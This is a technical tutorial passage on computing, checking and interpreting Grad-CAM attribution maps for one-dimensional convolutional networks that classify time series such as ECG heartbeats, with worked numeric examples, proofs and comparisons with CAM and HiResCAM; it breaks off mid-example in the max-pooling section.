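# Grad-CAM for one-dimensional convolutional networks: computing, checking and reading temporal attributions

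## One-dimensional convolutional networks and class activation maps

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) estimates which parts of an input contributed to a convolutional neural network's particular answer. Its inventors designed it for images. On a network that classifies time series, it scores each stretch of time. People usually draw the scores as colour over the signal, with red where the signal supported the answer and blue where it contributed little.

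A time series is an ordered list of measurements, one per time step. When several sensors record in parallel, each supplies one variable, so the twelve leads of a standard electrocardiogram (ECG) are twelve variables. A time-series classifier takes a series and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples.

On an ECG, the electrical activation of the heart's lower chambers appears as a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex. In Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) syndrome, an extra pathway lets the signal reach those chambers early, so the spike is wider and begins with a slurred ramp called the delta wave. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, trained networks to identify which of 24 heart regions contains the extra pathway, using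 8,842 simulated ECGs of 200 time steps each. A simpler task is enough to explain the methods and will be the running example: classifying one beat from one lead as "normal" or "WPW".

### From a heartbeat to a class score

A filter is a short list of numbers that slides along the series. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the measurements underneath and adds up the products. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) introduces the idea with the filter (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which computes a moving average. The filter (−1, 0, 1) is more useful for a heartbeat. It subtracts the previous measurement from the next one, so it measures slope. Applied to a toy beat of 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, it gives 1, 4, 0, −4, −1, which is positive as the beat rises and negative as it falls.

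Next comes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The toy results become 1, 4, 0, 0, 0. This list is a feature map, the output of one convolutional filter, with one number for each position. A position is one place along the time axis of a layer's output. Here a large number at a position means that the signal climbs steeply there. (The toy map has five positions for seven time steps because the filter runs out of room at the ends. Networks often pad the series with zeros so that the lengths match.)

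The filter applies the same weights at every position, so it detects a rise wherever it occurs in the beat. A network with a separate weight for each time step would have to learn to detect the same rise separately at each position. Training sets the filter's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many passes through the labelled examples to reduce the classification error.

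A layer has many filters, each of which produces a feature map. Each filter in the next layer slides over all of these maps together, so it can respond to combinations of features. If first-layer filters detect slopes, a second-layer filter can detect a gentle slope that runs into a steep one, roughly the shape of a delta wave. Each position in a deeper layer also depends on a longer stretch of the original series, called its receptive field.

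Much of the work on class activation maps for time series uses the fully convolutional network (FCN) that Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) introduced in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. It has three convolutional layers with 128, 256 and 128 filters, of lengths 8, 5 and 3. After each convolution come batch normalisation, a rescaling that steadies training, and a ReLU. None of these steps shortens the series, so for a beat of 200 time steps, the last convolutional layer produces 128 feature maps of 200 positions each, or 25,600 numbers.

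The head is everything in the network after the convolutional layer one wants to explain, and it turns that layer's feature maps into class scores. The FCN has a very simple head. Global average pooling replaces each of the 128 feature maps with its mean over all positions. For each class, the network then multiplies each mean by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the class score, or logit.

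In the toy case, the climbing filter's map has a mean of 1. A second filter, (1, 0, −1), responds to falls, and its map, 0, 0, 0, 4, 1, also has a mean of 1. If the WPW class has weights of 3 for the climbing filter and −1 for the falling filter, the WPW score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2. Softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With scores of 2 for WPW and 0 for normal, the probabilities are about 88% for WPW and 12% for normal.

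Grad-CAM also requires the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes when some number inside the network changes slightly. If the 4 in the climbing map is raised to 4.1, the map's mean rises by 0.02 and the WPW score by 0.06, so the gradient of the score at that position is 0.06 divided by 0.1, or 0.6. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, because they show which way to adjust each weight. Grad-CAM keeps the weights fixed and takes gradients with respect to the feature maps. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) describes this gradient as how much the output would change if one element of a feature map were to change. A single backward pass through the head computes it for all 25,600 elements.

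### Why score each time step

An attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the parts of the input. For time series, *TimeSliver* (2026) defines it as a set of importance scores, one per time point, split into positive contributions that push the prediction toward the predicted class and negative ones that push it away. A plot of these scores is commonly called a "saliency map" or "heatmap". Each attribution is for one series and one class, so the same classifier can produce quite different maps for two beats, or for two classes on the same beat.

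Such scores are useful in practice because a classifier can do well on its training data for a bad reason. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) used GunPoint, a small public dataset of hand movements with two classes. They added a spike at the first time step of every training series in one class and left the test series unchanged. A standard network's test accuracy fell from 90% with clean training data to 49%, no better than chance, because the network had learned to rely on the spike. The same change clearly affected 24 of the 40 datasets they tried.

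Training accuracy would not have revealed this, but scores per time step did. Ibarra and colleagues computed the gradient of the training error with respect to the input at each time step and averaged it over each class. The values were spread fairly evenly along the series on the clean GunPoint data but concentrated around the spike on the doctored data. This score is much simpler than Grad-CAM, but people use Grad-CAM for the same kind of check. *Interpretable temporal fusion network of multi- and multi-class arrhythmia classification* (2025), for example, applies it to ECGs to verify that the labels are based on informative features.

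The scores for the WPW beat can be checked against the features a cardiologist would read. Ragonesi and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and two related methods all highlighted the QRS complex and the delta wave. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. They looked only at ECGs that the network had classified correctly, and they had already cropped the recordings to the part around the QRS complex, so there was little else to highlight.

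Scores along the time axis are also suited only to evidence that occurs at particular times. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes an ECG classifier that, for some classes, relied on the mean of the whole signal instead of anything a cardiologist would use. This was discovered only after the scores were converted from time to frequency.

### Class activation mapping comes to time series

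Convolutional networks for one-dimensional signals came after those for images. Engineers used to reshape vibration recordings into rectangles so that image networks could process them, and they usually converted heartbeat recordings into spectrograms. Kiranyaz, Avci and colleagues (2019), in *1D Convolutional Neural Networks and Applications*, date the first compact networks that work directly on the signal to Kiranyaz's own 2015 work on patient-specific ECGs. Applications to motor faults, damaged structures and power electronics followed within a few years.

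Class activation mapping (CAM) came from image recognition at almost the same time. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) studied networks that end in global average pooling, which average each feature map and then weight the averages. They realised that applying the same weights to the feature maps before averaging gives a score for every location in the image. Their intuition was that each feature map is a "map of the presence" of some visual pattern, so the weighted sum shows where the patterns that matter for a class occur.

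A localisation test drew attention to class activation maps. Zhou and colleagues used networks trained only on labels for whole images, without object locations, and drew boxes around the high-scoring regions. On the ImageNet benchmark, their best system had an error of 37.1%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. AlexNet, a well-known earlier network that was trained on object locations, had an error of 34.2%.

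Wang and colleagues applied the method to time series the following year. It needed little change, because a series has one axis instead of an image's two and their FCN already ended in global average pooling. They showed maps for two datasets, one of which was CBF, a synthetic set whose three classes differ in shape. The map for one class highlighted a sharp drop, and the map for another highlighted a long plateau in the middle. They judged these few examples by eye and did not measure how often the maps were right. The evidence for the network's accuracy was stronger. It had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 18 of 44 benchmark datasets, more than any of the ten methods they compared it with. That result probably did as much as the maps to spread CAM among people who work with time series.

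Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the larger study, training 8,730 networks of nine designs on 97 datasets. Only the FCN and ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers, had the pooling layer that CAM needs. The team examined maps for both designs on two datasets.

The first was GunPoint. Two actors either draw a replica gun from a hip holster and aim it, or make the same movement with an empty hand and point a finger. The series records the horizontal position of the actor's right hand. Both networks classified almost every series correctly, and their maps looked alike. The maps were blue on the flat plateau, where the actor holds the aim, and red or yellow on the steep part where the hand rises and sometimes on the one where it comes down. Earlier researchers, using a quite different method that searches for short subsequences that distinguish the classes, had identified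 the lowering of the arm as the most important moment, which partly agrees with the maps. The dataset is less natural than it looks, because the curators of the benchmark archive staged it themselves in 2003, according to *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026).

Meat, the second dataset, contains infrared spectra of chicken, pork and turkey. Here the networks differed in accuracy, with ResNet reaching 97% and the FCN 83%. The FCN's maps for pork and turkey were red over a bump near the right-hand end, although the bump appears in the spectra of both meats and does not distinguish them. ResNet's maps were blue there. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues concluded that ResNet is more accurate because it filters out such uninformative regions. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, for instance by flattening the bump and checking whether the FCN's predictions changed.

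Meat has no time axis, because its spectra are ordered by wavelength. Swelam and colleagues count 49 of the archive's 128 datasets as ordered but not temporal. CAM still works on them, because a filter can slide along any ordered sequence.

Convolutional networks now have strong competition on this archive. *TimEE* (Küken, Hoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that takes a dataset's labelled examples as input along with the new series, so it needs no training on that dataset. Among the methods compared, it ranked first on one of two accuracy measures and third on the other. Grad-CAM is a tool for networks with convolutional layers, which are still common in the ECG and sensor work that uses it.

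### Grad-CAM and the last convolutional layer

CAM requires a network that applies global average pooling to its feature maps and passes the result directly to the final layer. Anyone with a different network had to rebuild and retrain it, which usually made it less accurate. For VGG-16, a standard image network, the rebuilt version misclassified 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original.

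*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the requirement. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, instead of by the final layer's weights. A gradient exists for any differentiable head, so the method works without retraining on networks with several fully connected layers, and even on networks that caption images or answer questions about them. In the localisation test, Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16 did about as well as CAM on the rebuilt one. Its error was slightly lower with one guess allowed (56.5% against 57.2%) and slightly higher with five (46.4% against 45.1%). Grad-CAM's main advantages were that it was more convenient and avoided CAM's loss of classification accuracy.

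With the restriction gone, the user has to pick a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer. Earlier research had found that deeper layers capture more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, while shallow layers register edges. But the fully connected layers after the convolutions lose spatial information, so the last convolutional layer should offer "the best compromise" between meaning and location. They also found that, in a ResNet, maps from shallower layers distinguished less well between classes.

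The argument largely applies to heartbeats too. Early feature maps respond to slopes, which occur in every beat, normal or not. Late ones can respond to a slurred ramp that leads into a wide spike. Global average pooling then merges all the positions, so the network retains how much of that shape the beat contained but not when it occurred. Work on time series has mostly used the last convolutional layer for the same reason. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), an EEG study of depression, applies Grad-CAM to the final convolutional block before pooling, on the grounds that it holds the most abstract features that still keep their temporal structure.

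It is less clear how far the premise holds for signals. When Wang and colleagues plotted the filters of their FCN, the filters in deeper layers looked much like those in earlier ones, and they took this as a sign that the local patterns are similar throughout. This is weak evidence, because deep filters work on feature maps rather than the raw signal, so two filters that look alike can respond to very different things. Still, the case for using the last layer comes from photographs, where objects are much more complex than edges, and a single heartbeat may have fewer levels of structure. Grad-CAM does not require the last layer, since one can compute the gradients at any convolutional layer.

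## Computing a score for each position when the network averages over time

Many time-series classifiers, including Wang and colleagues' FCN and Ragonesi and colleagues' ECG networks, end with global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. In these networks, each score in a Grad-CAM map is an exact share of the class score, which can be shown with a few lines of algebra.

An example small enough to work by hand helps. Suppose the last layer has two filters and four positions, and that for one beat the feature maps are

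A₁ = (0, 2, 4, 0) and A₂ = (1, 1, 0, 2).

Suppose the first filter responds to slurred ramps and the second to narrow spikes. For the WPW class, the linear layer multiplies the two means by class weights of 2 and −1. It then adds a bias of 0.5, which does not depend on the input.

### The procedure

Aₖ(t) is the value of feature map k at position t, and T is the number of positions in the layer, which can differ from the number of time steps in the input. The two are equal in the FCN, but in the network that *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* examines, the last block has fewer positions than the input's 400 time steps.

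The forward pass comes first. It produces the feature maps, their means mₖ and the class score y:

mₖ = (1/T) Σₜ Aₖ(t)

y = Σₖ wₖ mₖ + b

Here wₖ is the class weight for map k and b is the bias. In the example the means are 1.5 and 1, so the WPW score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The next step is to choose a class, usually the one the network predicted, though any class will do. Selvaraju and colleagues use the class score before softmax, so the other classes' scores don't enter the calculation.

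Grad-CAM then computes the gradient of that score at every position of every feature map, ∂y/∂Aₖ(t). Raising the 4 in A₁ to 5 raises the map's mean by 1/4 and the class score by 2/4, or 0.5. Raising any of the other three values by 1 has the same effect, so the gradient is 0.5 at all four positions of A₁. By the same reasoning, it is −0.25 at all four positions of A₂.

Averaging the gradient over positions gives the map weight:

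αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t)

The average of four equal numbers is the number itself, so the map weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The last step multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results at each position:

M(t) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t)

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × A₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| −0.25 × A₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Signed map M | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |

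Position 3 supports WPW most, position 2 supports it a little, and the other two count against it. Grad-CAM as published then applies a ReLU to the map, but the algebra below is for the signed map before that step.

In pseudocode, for one series x and one class c:

```
put the network in evaluation mode
A, y  = forward pass on x        # A: K feature maps by T positions
G     = gradient of y[c] with respect to A      # same shape as A
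for each map k:
    alpha[k] = mean of G[k, t] over t
for each position t:
    M[t] = sum of alpha[k] * A[k, t] over k
return M                         # the signed map, T scores
```

Nothing here is specific to heartbeats. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) describes the same sequence of steps for seismic recordings.

### Why the scores add up

The signed map in the example sums to 2.0, which is the class score of 2.5 minus the bias of 0.5. The sum always equals the class score minus the bias when one linear layer follows global average pooling.

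To prove it, start with the gradient. Each value in a feature map makes up 1/T of the map's mean, and the linear layer multiplies that mean by wₖ. So, at every position,

∂y/∂Aₖ(t) = wₖ/T.

The right-hand side does not contain t. The average over positions is therefore also wₖ/T, which makes αₖ = wₖ/T and

M(t) = (1/T) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t).

Now add up the scores over all positions and swap the order of the two sums:

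Σₜ M(t) = Σₖ wₖ [(1/T) Σₜ Aₖ(t)] = Σₖ wₖ mₖ = y − b.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) uses the same swap to show that a network produces the same class score whether it averages the feature maps and then applies the linear layer, or applies the linear layer at each position and then averages. So one can think of the FCN as scoring each position separately and averaging the scores. In the example, the scores at the four positions are −1, 3, 8 and −2. Their average is 2, and adding the bias of 0.5 gives 2.5.

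Each entry is the amount that its position contributes to the class score, measured by how far the score falls when the feature maps are zeroed there. Zeroing both feature maps only at position 3 lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, a drop of exactly M(3) = 2. Zeroing them at positions 2 and 3 together lowers the score by 2.75, the sum of the two entries. The positions don't interact because the head only adds them together.

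This differs from asking where the class score is most sensitive. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) distinguishes two ways a feature can be important: changing it would change the output a lot, or it makes a large numerical contribution to the output. With global average pooling, all four positions of A₁ have the same sensitivity, 0.5, so a plot of the gradient alone would be a flat line. Their contributions are 0, 1, 2 and 0. A ramp at position 1 would have counted as much as the one at position 3, but the filter detected none there. All the variation over time in the Grad-CAM map comes from the feature maps, and the choice of class affects it only through one weight per feature map.

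The bias does not belong to any position. If it were −2.5 instead of 0.5, the WPW score would be −0.5, but the signed map would not change. Two networks can therefore produce identical maps for a beat and classify it differently. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by setting the bias to zero, which they said had little or no effect on accuracy. Spreading the bias evenly, by adding 0.125 to each position here, would make the sum equal the class score but would add no information about when the evidence occurred.

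The decomposition is exact only for the head. Given the feature maps, it shows how much each position contributes, but not which time steps in the beat made the filters respond.

### CAM, HiResCAM and the missing 1/T

CAM uses the class weights directly. In the example, this gives 2A₁ − A₂ = (−1, 3, 8, −2), which is the Grad-CAM map multiplied by four, the number of positions. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and feature map position by position instead of averaging the gradient first. Since the gradient is the same at every position, the HiResCAM map is identical to Grad-CAM's. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that all three methods agree on these networks up to the constant. For their experiments, they had to build variants of two standard image networks without global average pooling so that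 the methods could produce different maps.

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) show in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* that two more methods give the same map as Grad-CAM at the last layer of such a network. One is their own XGrad-CAM, which averages the gradient but gives more weight to positions where the feature map is large. The other is Ablation-CAM, which uses no gradients. It sets a whole feature map to zero, measures how far the class score falls, and (in Fu and colleagues' version) divides the drop by the sum of the map's values. In the example, removing A₁ lowers the score by 3 and removing A₂ raises it by 1, so the weights are 3/6 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25, the same as Grad-CAM's.

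For an FCN, or for the ResNet that Wang and colleagues also tested, it therefore doesn't matter which of these methods a study uses at the last layer, and one method can't confirm another. If a study computes CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for such a network and they all highlight the same part of the heartbeat, the three maps count as a single result.

Published formulas differ on this constant, which has caused some confusion. In their main text, Selvaraju and colleagues state that on a CAM network the map weight equals the class weight. But their definition averages the gradient, so the map weight is actually the class weight divided by the number of positions, which in the example is 0.5 rather than 2. They note in their appendix that the main text omits this factor, and that it disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

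The loose notation goes back to the original CAM paper, in which Zhou and colleagues describe global average pooling as an average but write it as a plain sum. With a sum, the CAM scores add up to the class score, as they say. With a true average, they add up to T times the class score. Wang and colleagues carried the plain sum over to time series, as did Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who note that they omit the denominator for simplicity. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) also defines the Grad-CAM weight as a sum of gradients. That gives weights of 2 and −1 in the example, so "Grad-CAM" in that notation is the same as CAM.

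Multiplying every score by four does not change a single picture if the colour scale runs from the map's own minimum to its own maximum. The scaling matters when comparing raw scores between series of different lengths, which an FCN can accept because pooling works for any number of positions. Suppose the beat in the example continued for four more positions at which neither filter responded. The means would halve, and the class score would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. The Grad-CAM score at position 3 would also halve, from 2 to 1, while the CAM score would stay at 8.

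Both scores are correct. The CAM score measures how strongly the features at that position favour the class, while the Grad-CAM score measures how much the position added to this particular class score. Each position adds less in a longer series. Anyone who reports raw values should state which version they used.

### A nonlinear head after the pooling

Some networks put one or more hidden layers between the pooling and the class scores. The class score is then some nonlinear function of the means, y = g(m₁, m₂, …), so CAM no longer applies but Grad-CAM does. By the chain rule,

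∂y/∂Aₖ(t) = (1/T) ∂g/∂mₖ.

Again, t does not appear on the right-hand side. Pooling discards the order of the positions before the nonlinear head, so the gradient is the same at every position. Averaging the gradient over positions therefore leaves it unchanged, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still give identical maps.

The scores need no longer sum to the class score, however. Adding them up gives

Σₜ M(t) = Σₖ mₖ ∂g/∂mₖ,

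which equals y − b when g is linear but not in general. To see the difference, keep the same feature maps and put one hidden unit in the head:

h = ReLU(2m₁ − m₂ − 1), y = h + 0.5.

With means of 1.5 and 1, the hidden unit outputs 1 and the class score is 1.5. The gradient with respect to the means is still 2 and −1, so the signed map is still (−0.25, 0.75, 2, −0.5), which sums to 2.0. But the class score minus the output bias is now 1.0. The two differ because the hidden unit subtracts a threshold of 1, which the map doesn't assign to any position.

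Srinivas and Fleuret give the general rule. In a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the gradient times the input, summed over all inputs, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the network has biases, the sum must also include each bias times the gradient of the output with respect to it. For this head, the map contributes 2.0, the hidden unit's bias −1 and the output bias 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

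Batch normalisation layers also count as biases in this rule, because they subtract stored averages. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks these hidden constants are often much larger than the explicit biases. If the head contains batch normalisation, the map could therefore omit a large part of the class score.

Smooth nonlinear functions leave a different kind of remainder. If a head squared a mean m, the gradient times the mean would be 2m², twice the actual output. *MSCGC-KAN* (Gong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses such functions to classify emotions from EEG. Its head combines each hidden value with its square, sine and hyperbolic tangent, although it flattens the features instead of averaging them.

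Fu and colleagues measured the remainder, or bias term, as a fraction of the class score on 1,000 images for each of five well-known image networks. On average it was small at the last convolutional layer and large at shallow ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the networks were all image classifiers, and some of them do not use global average pooling. The remainder is easy to calculate for a time-series network by subtracting the map's sum from the class score.

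The individual scores also lose their exact meaning. In the example with the hidden unit, zeroing position 3 reduces the first mean to 0.5, which switches the unit off. The class score falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, although the map gives position 3 a score of 2. If the ramp had been half as strong, A₁ would be (0, 1, 2, 0) and the unit would already be off. The gradient would then be zero and the map blank, even though the filter detected the ramp.

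Selvaraju and colleagues describe the map weight as a "partial linearization" of the head, the part of the network after the feature maps, and that description fits here. The map shows what each position would contribute if the head were linear, with the slope it has at this input. How good the approximation is depends on the head.

### Cost

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass per series and one backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. In an FCN, the backward pass crosses only the linear layer and the pooling. For a beat of 200 time steps, it returns 25,600 gradients with at most 128 distinct values, one for each feature map. Dividing the class weights in the linear layer by T gives the same values without a backward pass.

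Maps for additional classes take little extra computation because the feature maps stay the same. For a one-dimensional network with Ragonesi and colleagues' 24 classes, a single matrix multiplication of class weights and feature maps would produce all 24 maps for a beat.

Methods that rerun the network many times are much slower than Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, Fu and colleagues measured 0.021 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and 0.735 seconds for Ablation-CAM, which needs hundreds of forward passes. Either would probably be fast enough for a few beats on a small one-dimensional network, but the difference adds up over a large dataset.

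### Checks for an implementation

The most useful check is the sum test. When a single linear layer follows the pooling, the signed map should sum to the class score minus the bias, to within rounding error. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a closely related check, in which gradient times input plus the bias terms reproduced a network's output to within about 10⁻¹⁵. Single-precision arithmetic is coarser, so one can expect agreement to about five or six significant figures, but a discrepancy in the second figure is a bug.

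Several easy mistakes change the sum, and many of them still produce a plausible picture. In the four-position example, where the right answer is 2.0, they have these effects:

| Mistake | Sum of the map |
|---|---|
| Adding up the gradient over positions instead of averaging it | 8.0 |
| Applying the ReLU to the map before adding up the scores | 2.75 |
| Stretching the map to eight time steps first, by repeating each score | 4.0 |
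| Averaging the class score over a batch of ten beats before taking the gradient | 0.2 |
| Taking the gradient of the probability (with the other class's score fixed at 0) | 0.14 |
| Taking the feature maps from before their own ReLU | 0.125 |

The last mistake is easy to make because many software libraries treat the convolution, the batch normalisation and the ReLU as separate layers, so "the last convolutional layer" sounds like the convolution alone. Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps after the ReLU. Suppose that before the ReLU the two maps in the example were (−3, 2, 4, −1) and (1, 1, −2, 2). The gradient is zero wherever the ReLU blocks a negative value, so the average gradients become 0.25 and −0.1875 instead of 0.5 and −0.25. The resulting map is (−0.94, 0.31, 1.38, −0.63). It still peaks at position 3, so a reader would not notice the mistake from the plot.

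A second check detects this error directly by subtracting each feature map's smallest gradient from its largest. The difference should be zero for both linear and nonlinear heads, as long as global average pooling comes immediately after the chosen layer. If it is not zero, either the code has taken the feature maps from the wrong place or something in the head treats positions differently.

The sum test also misses some errors, such as positions in the wrong order, because reordering the scores leaves their total unchanged. To check the order, one can set all the feature maps to zero at one position and run the head again. With a linear head, the class score should fall by exactly that position's entry, whichever position is chosen.

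The sum test may also fail to reveal that the network is in training mode. In this mode, many networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of values on every pass, and batch normalisation rescales each series using the other series in the batch. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* warns that with dropout active, separate passes disagree because they use different random selections. If the class score and the gradient come from the same pass, though, they share the same selection and the sum comes out right, even though the network differs from the one used for predictions. Comparing the class score with the one from an ordinary prediction on the same beat can reveal the problem.

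For a nonlinear head, the signed map in the sum test should sum to the dot product of the pooled means and the gradient of the class score with respect to those means. Any difference between this dot product and the class score comes from the head, not from an error in the code.

A large gap is also normal when the network has no global average pooling. Fu and colleagues found that on VGG-16, which passes its last feature maps to fully connected layers position by position, the sum of the Grad-CAM map differed from the class score by 30% on average.

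## Networks that do not average over time

Many one-dimensional networks have no global average pooling. *UniCoMTE* (2025) describes a publicly released ECG classifier whose last convolutional block feeds one fully connected layer, a linear layer with a separate weight for each input. The network in *Heart failure classification using deep learning to extract spatiotemporal features from ECG* has three fully connected layers. In *Explainable hybrid deep learning framework with Grad-CAM for heartbeat-level arrhythmia classification*, Sundaramoorthy and Karunanidhi (2026) combine convolutions with a recurrent layer, which reads a sequence in order, and explain the result with Grad-CAM.

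Heads like these can treat the same feature differently depending on where in the series it occurs. Grad-CAM still gives each feature map a single weight, so its attribution map can highlight a stretch of the heartbeat that had no effect on the class score.

### Flattened feature maps

A fully connected layer takes one list of numbers, so the network first flattens the feature maps, which means writing them out one after another. Suppose there is only one feature map, with four positions, and for some beat it is

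A = (1, 0, 4, 1).

Suppose the linear layer's weights for the WPW class are (4, 0, 0, 0), with no bias. The class score is 4 × 1 = 4, and all of it comes from position 1. Changing the value at position 3 from 4 to 0 or 40 would not change the score.

The gradient of the class score is the list of weights, (4, 0, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to get a map weight of 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by that weight. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the feature map position by position.

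| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Grad-CAM peaks at position 3, which the head does not use. If the value there rose from 4 to 40, the peak would grow tenfold and the prediction would stay the same. The sum test from the last section detects the problem, because the Grad-CAM map adds up to 6 and the class score is 4.

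Draelos and Carin trace the fault to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. Because the averaging leaves one weight for each feature map, Grad-CAM can only rescale the whole map or flip its sign. It loses any rescaling or change of sign that the head applies at particular positions.

The sign can therefore be wrong too. With weights of (3, −1, −1, 3), the average is again 1 and the Grad-CAM map is again (1, 0, 4, 1). But the class score is 3 − 4 + 3 = 2, and position 3, where the map is highest, is the only evidence against WPW. With weights of (4, 0, −4, 0), the average is zero and the map is blank, although the class score is −12.

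In general, the two methods differ at position t by

Σₖ (αₖ − gₖ(t)) Aₖ(t),

where gₖ(t) is the gradient of the class score at position t of feature map k, and αₖ is its average over positions. The error is large where a feature map is large and its gradient is far from the average. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows what this amounts to. Grad-CAM is a first-order approximation that treats the class score as a function of each feature map's pooled value. If only the total of each map matters to the head, nothing is lost by averaging. A flattened head can use much more than the total.

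ECG work gives some reason to expect uneven weights. Sundaramoorthy and Karunanidhi cut their recordings into windows of 300 samples, with 99 before the peak of each QRS complex and 201 after it, so the peak always falls at the same place. A flattened head trained on such windows could learn to give weight to a slurred ramp just before the peak and ignore the same shape elsewhere. This would be sensible for a WPW classifier, but Grad-CAM would hide it by averaging the gradients over time.

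Position can matter even in a head that looks like an ordinary pooling layer. Betken, Micali and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Central limit theorems for the outputs of fully convolutional neural networks*, replace the plain average over time with a weighted sum whose weights the network learns. A penalty during training discourages neighbouring weights from differing much. They report better classifiers on about 30% of their benchmark datasets. If position t has pooling weight a(t), the class score is

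y = Σₖ wₖ Σₜ a(t) Aₖ(t) + b,

and the gradient is wₖ a(t). Grad-CAM replaces a(t) with its average, so every score is off by the ratio of the two. Where the learned weight is half the average, the Grad-CAM score is twice what it should be. The correction is easy here, because the same ratio applies to every feature map. A flattened layer has a separate pattern of weights for each feature map, so no such shortcut exists.

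### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM's score for position t is

H(t) = Σₖ gₖ(t) Aₖ(t).

In the pseudocode from the last section, this means deleting the loop that averages the gradient and using `G[k, t] * A[k, t]` in the final sum. It needs only the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin prove that these scores are exact when the last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer. The class score is then

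y = Σₖ Σₜ wₖ(t) Aₖ(t) + b,

with a separate weight for each position of each feature map. The gradient gₖ(t) is simply wₖ(t), so

H(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) Aₖ(t).

This is position t's contribution to the class score. The contributions add up to y − b, as Grad-CAM's scores do under global average pooling, the special case in which wₖ(t) is the same at every t.

Draelos and Carin compare each product to a term in a linear regression, the coefficient times the variable's value for one particular case.

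The proof covers only the last convolutional layer of a network whose head has one linear layer. In an FCN, for example, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree at the third and last convolutional layer but can disagree at the second. The second layer is followed by another convolution and a ReLU, which passes the gradient at some positions and blocks it at others, so the gradient varies over time.

Extra fully connected layers also break the proof. Take the same feature map, (1, 0, 4, 1), and a head with one hidden unit:

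y = ReLU(A(1) + A(3) − 4).

The class score is 1. The gradient is 1 at positions 1 and 3 and zero elsewhere, so the HiResCAM map is (1, 0, 4, 0), which sums to 5. The map makes position 3 look four times as important as position 1. But zeroing either one switches the unit off and reduces the class score to 0, so both positions are equally necessary to the score.

Something weaker survives in any differentiable head. If changing the feature maps at a position can never change the class score, the gradient there is zero, and so is the HiResCAM score. Grad-CAM lacks even this property. The converse does not hold, though, since a score of zero doesn't prove that the head ignored a position. Consider

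y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A(1)),

which rises with A(1) until A(1) reaches 1 and then stays flat. If A(1) is 4, the gradient is zero and HiResCAM leaves the position blank. Zeroing the position would still lower the class score from 1 to 0.

Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for arbitrary networks and layers. For sensitive applications, they recommended CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

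Gong and colleagues compute a one-dimensional Grad-CAM map from the features just before their EEG network flattens them. They interpret higher values as larger positive contributions to the class score, but note that these are not validated physiological markers. Because their network has both a flattened head and a nonlinear one, the values need not be contributions to the class score.

### Max pooling

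Global max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature map. It suits a class that depends on whether a pattern occurs at all, such as a single abnormal beat in a long recording. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) describes how all of the gradient goes to the position of the maximum.

Suppose the feature map is (0, 3.9, 0, 4) and the class weight is 2, with no bias. The maximum is 4, so the class score is 8. The gradient is (0, 0, 0, 2), which averages to 0.5. Grad-CAM gives

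(0, 1.95, 0, 2),

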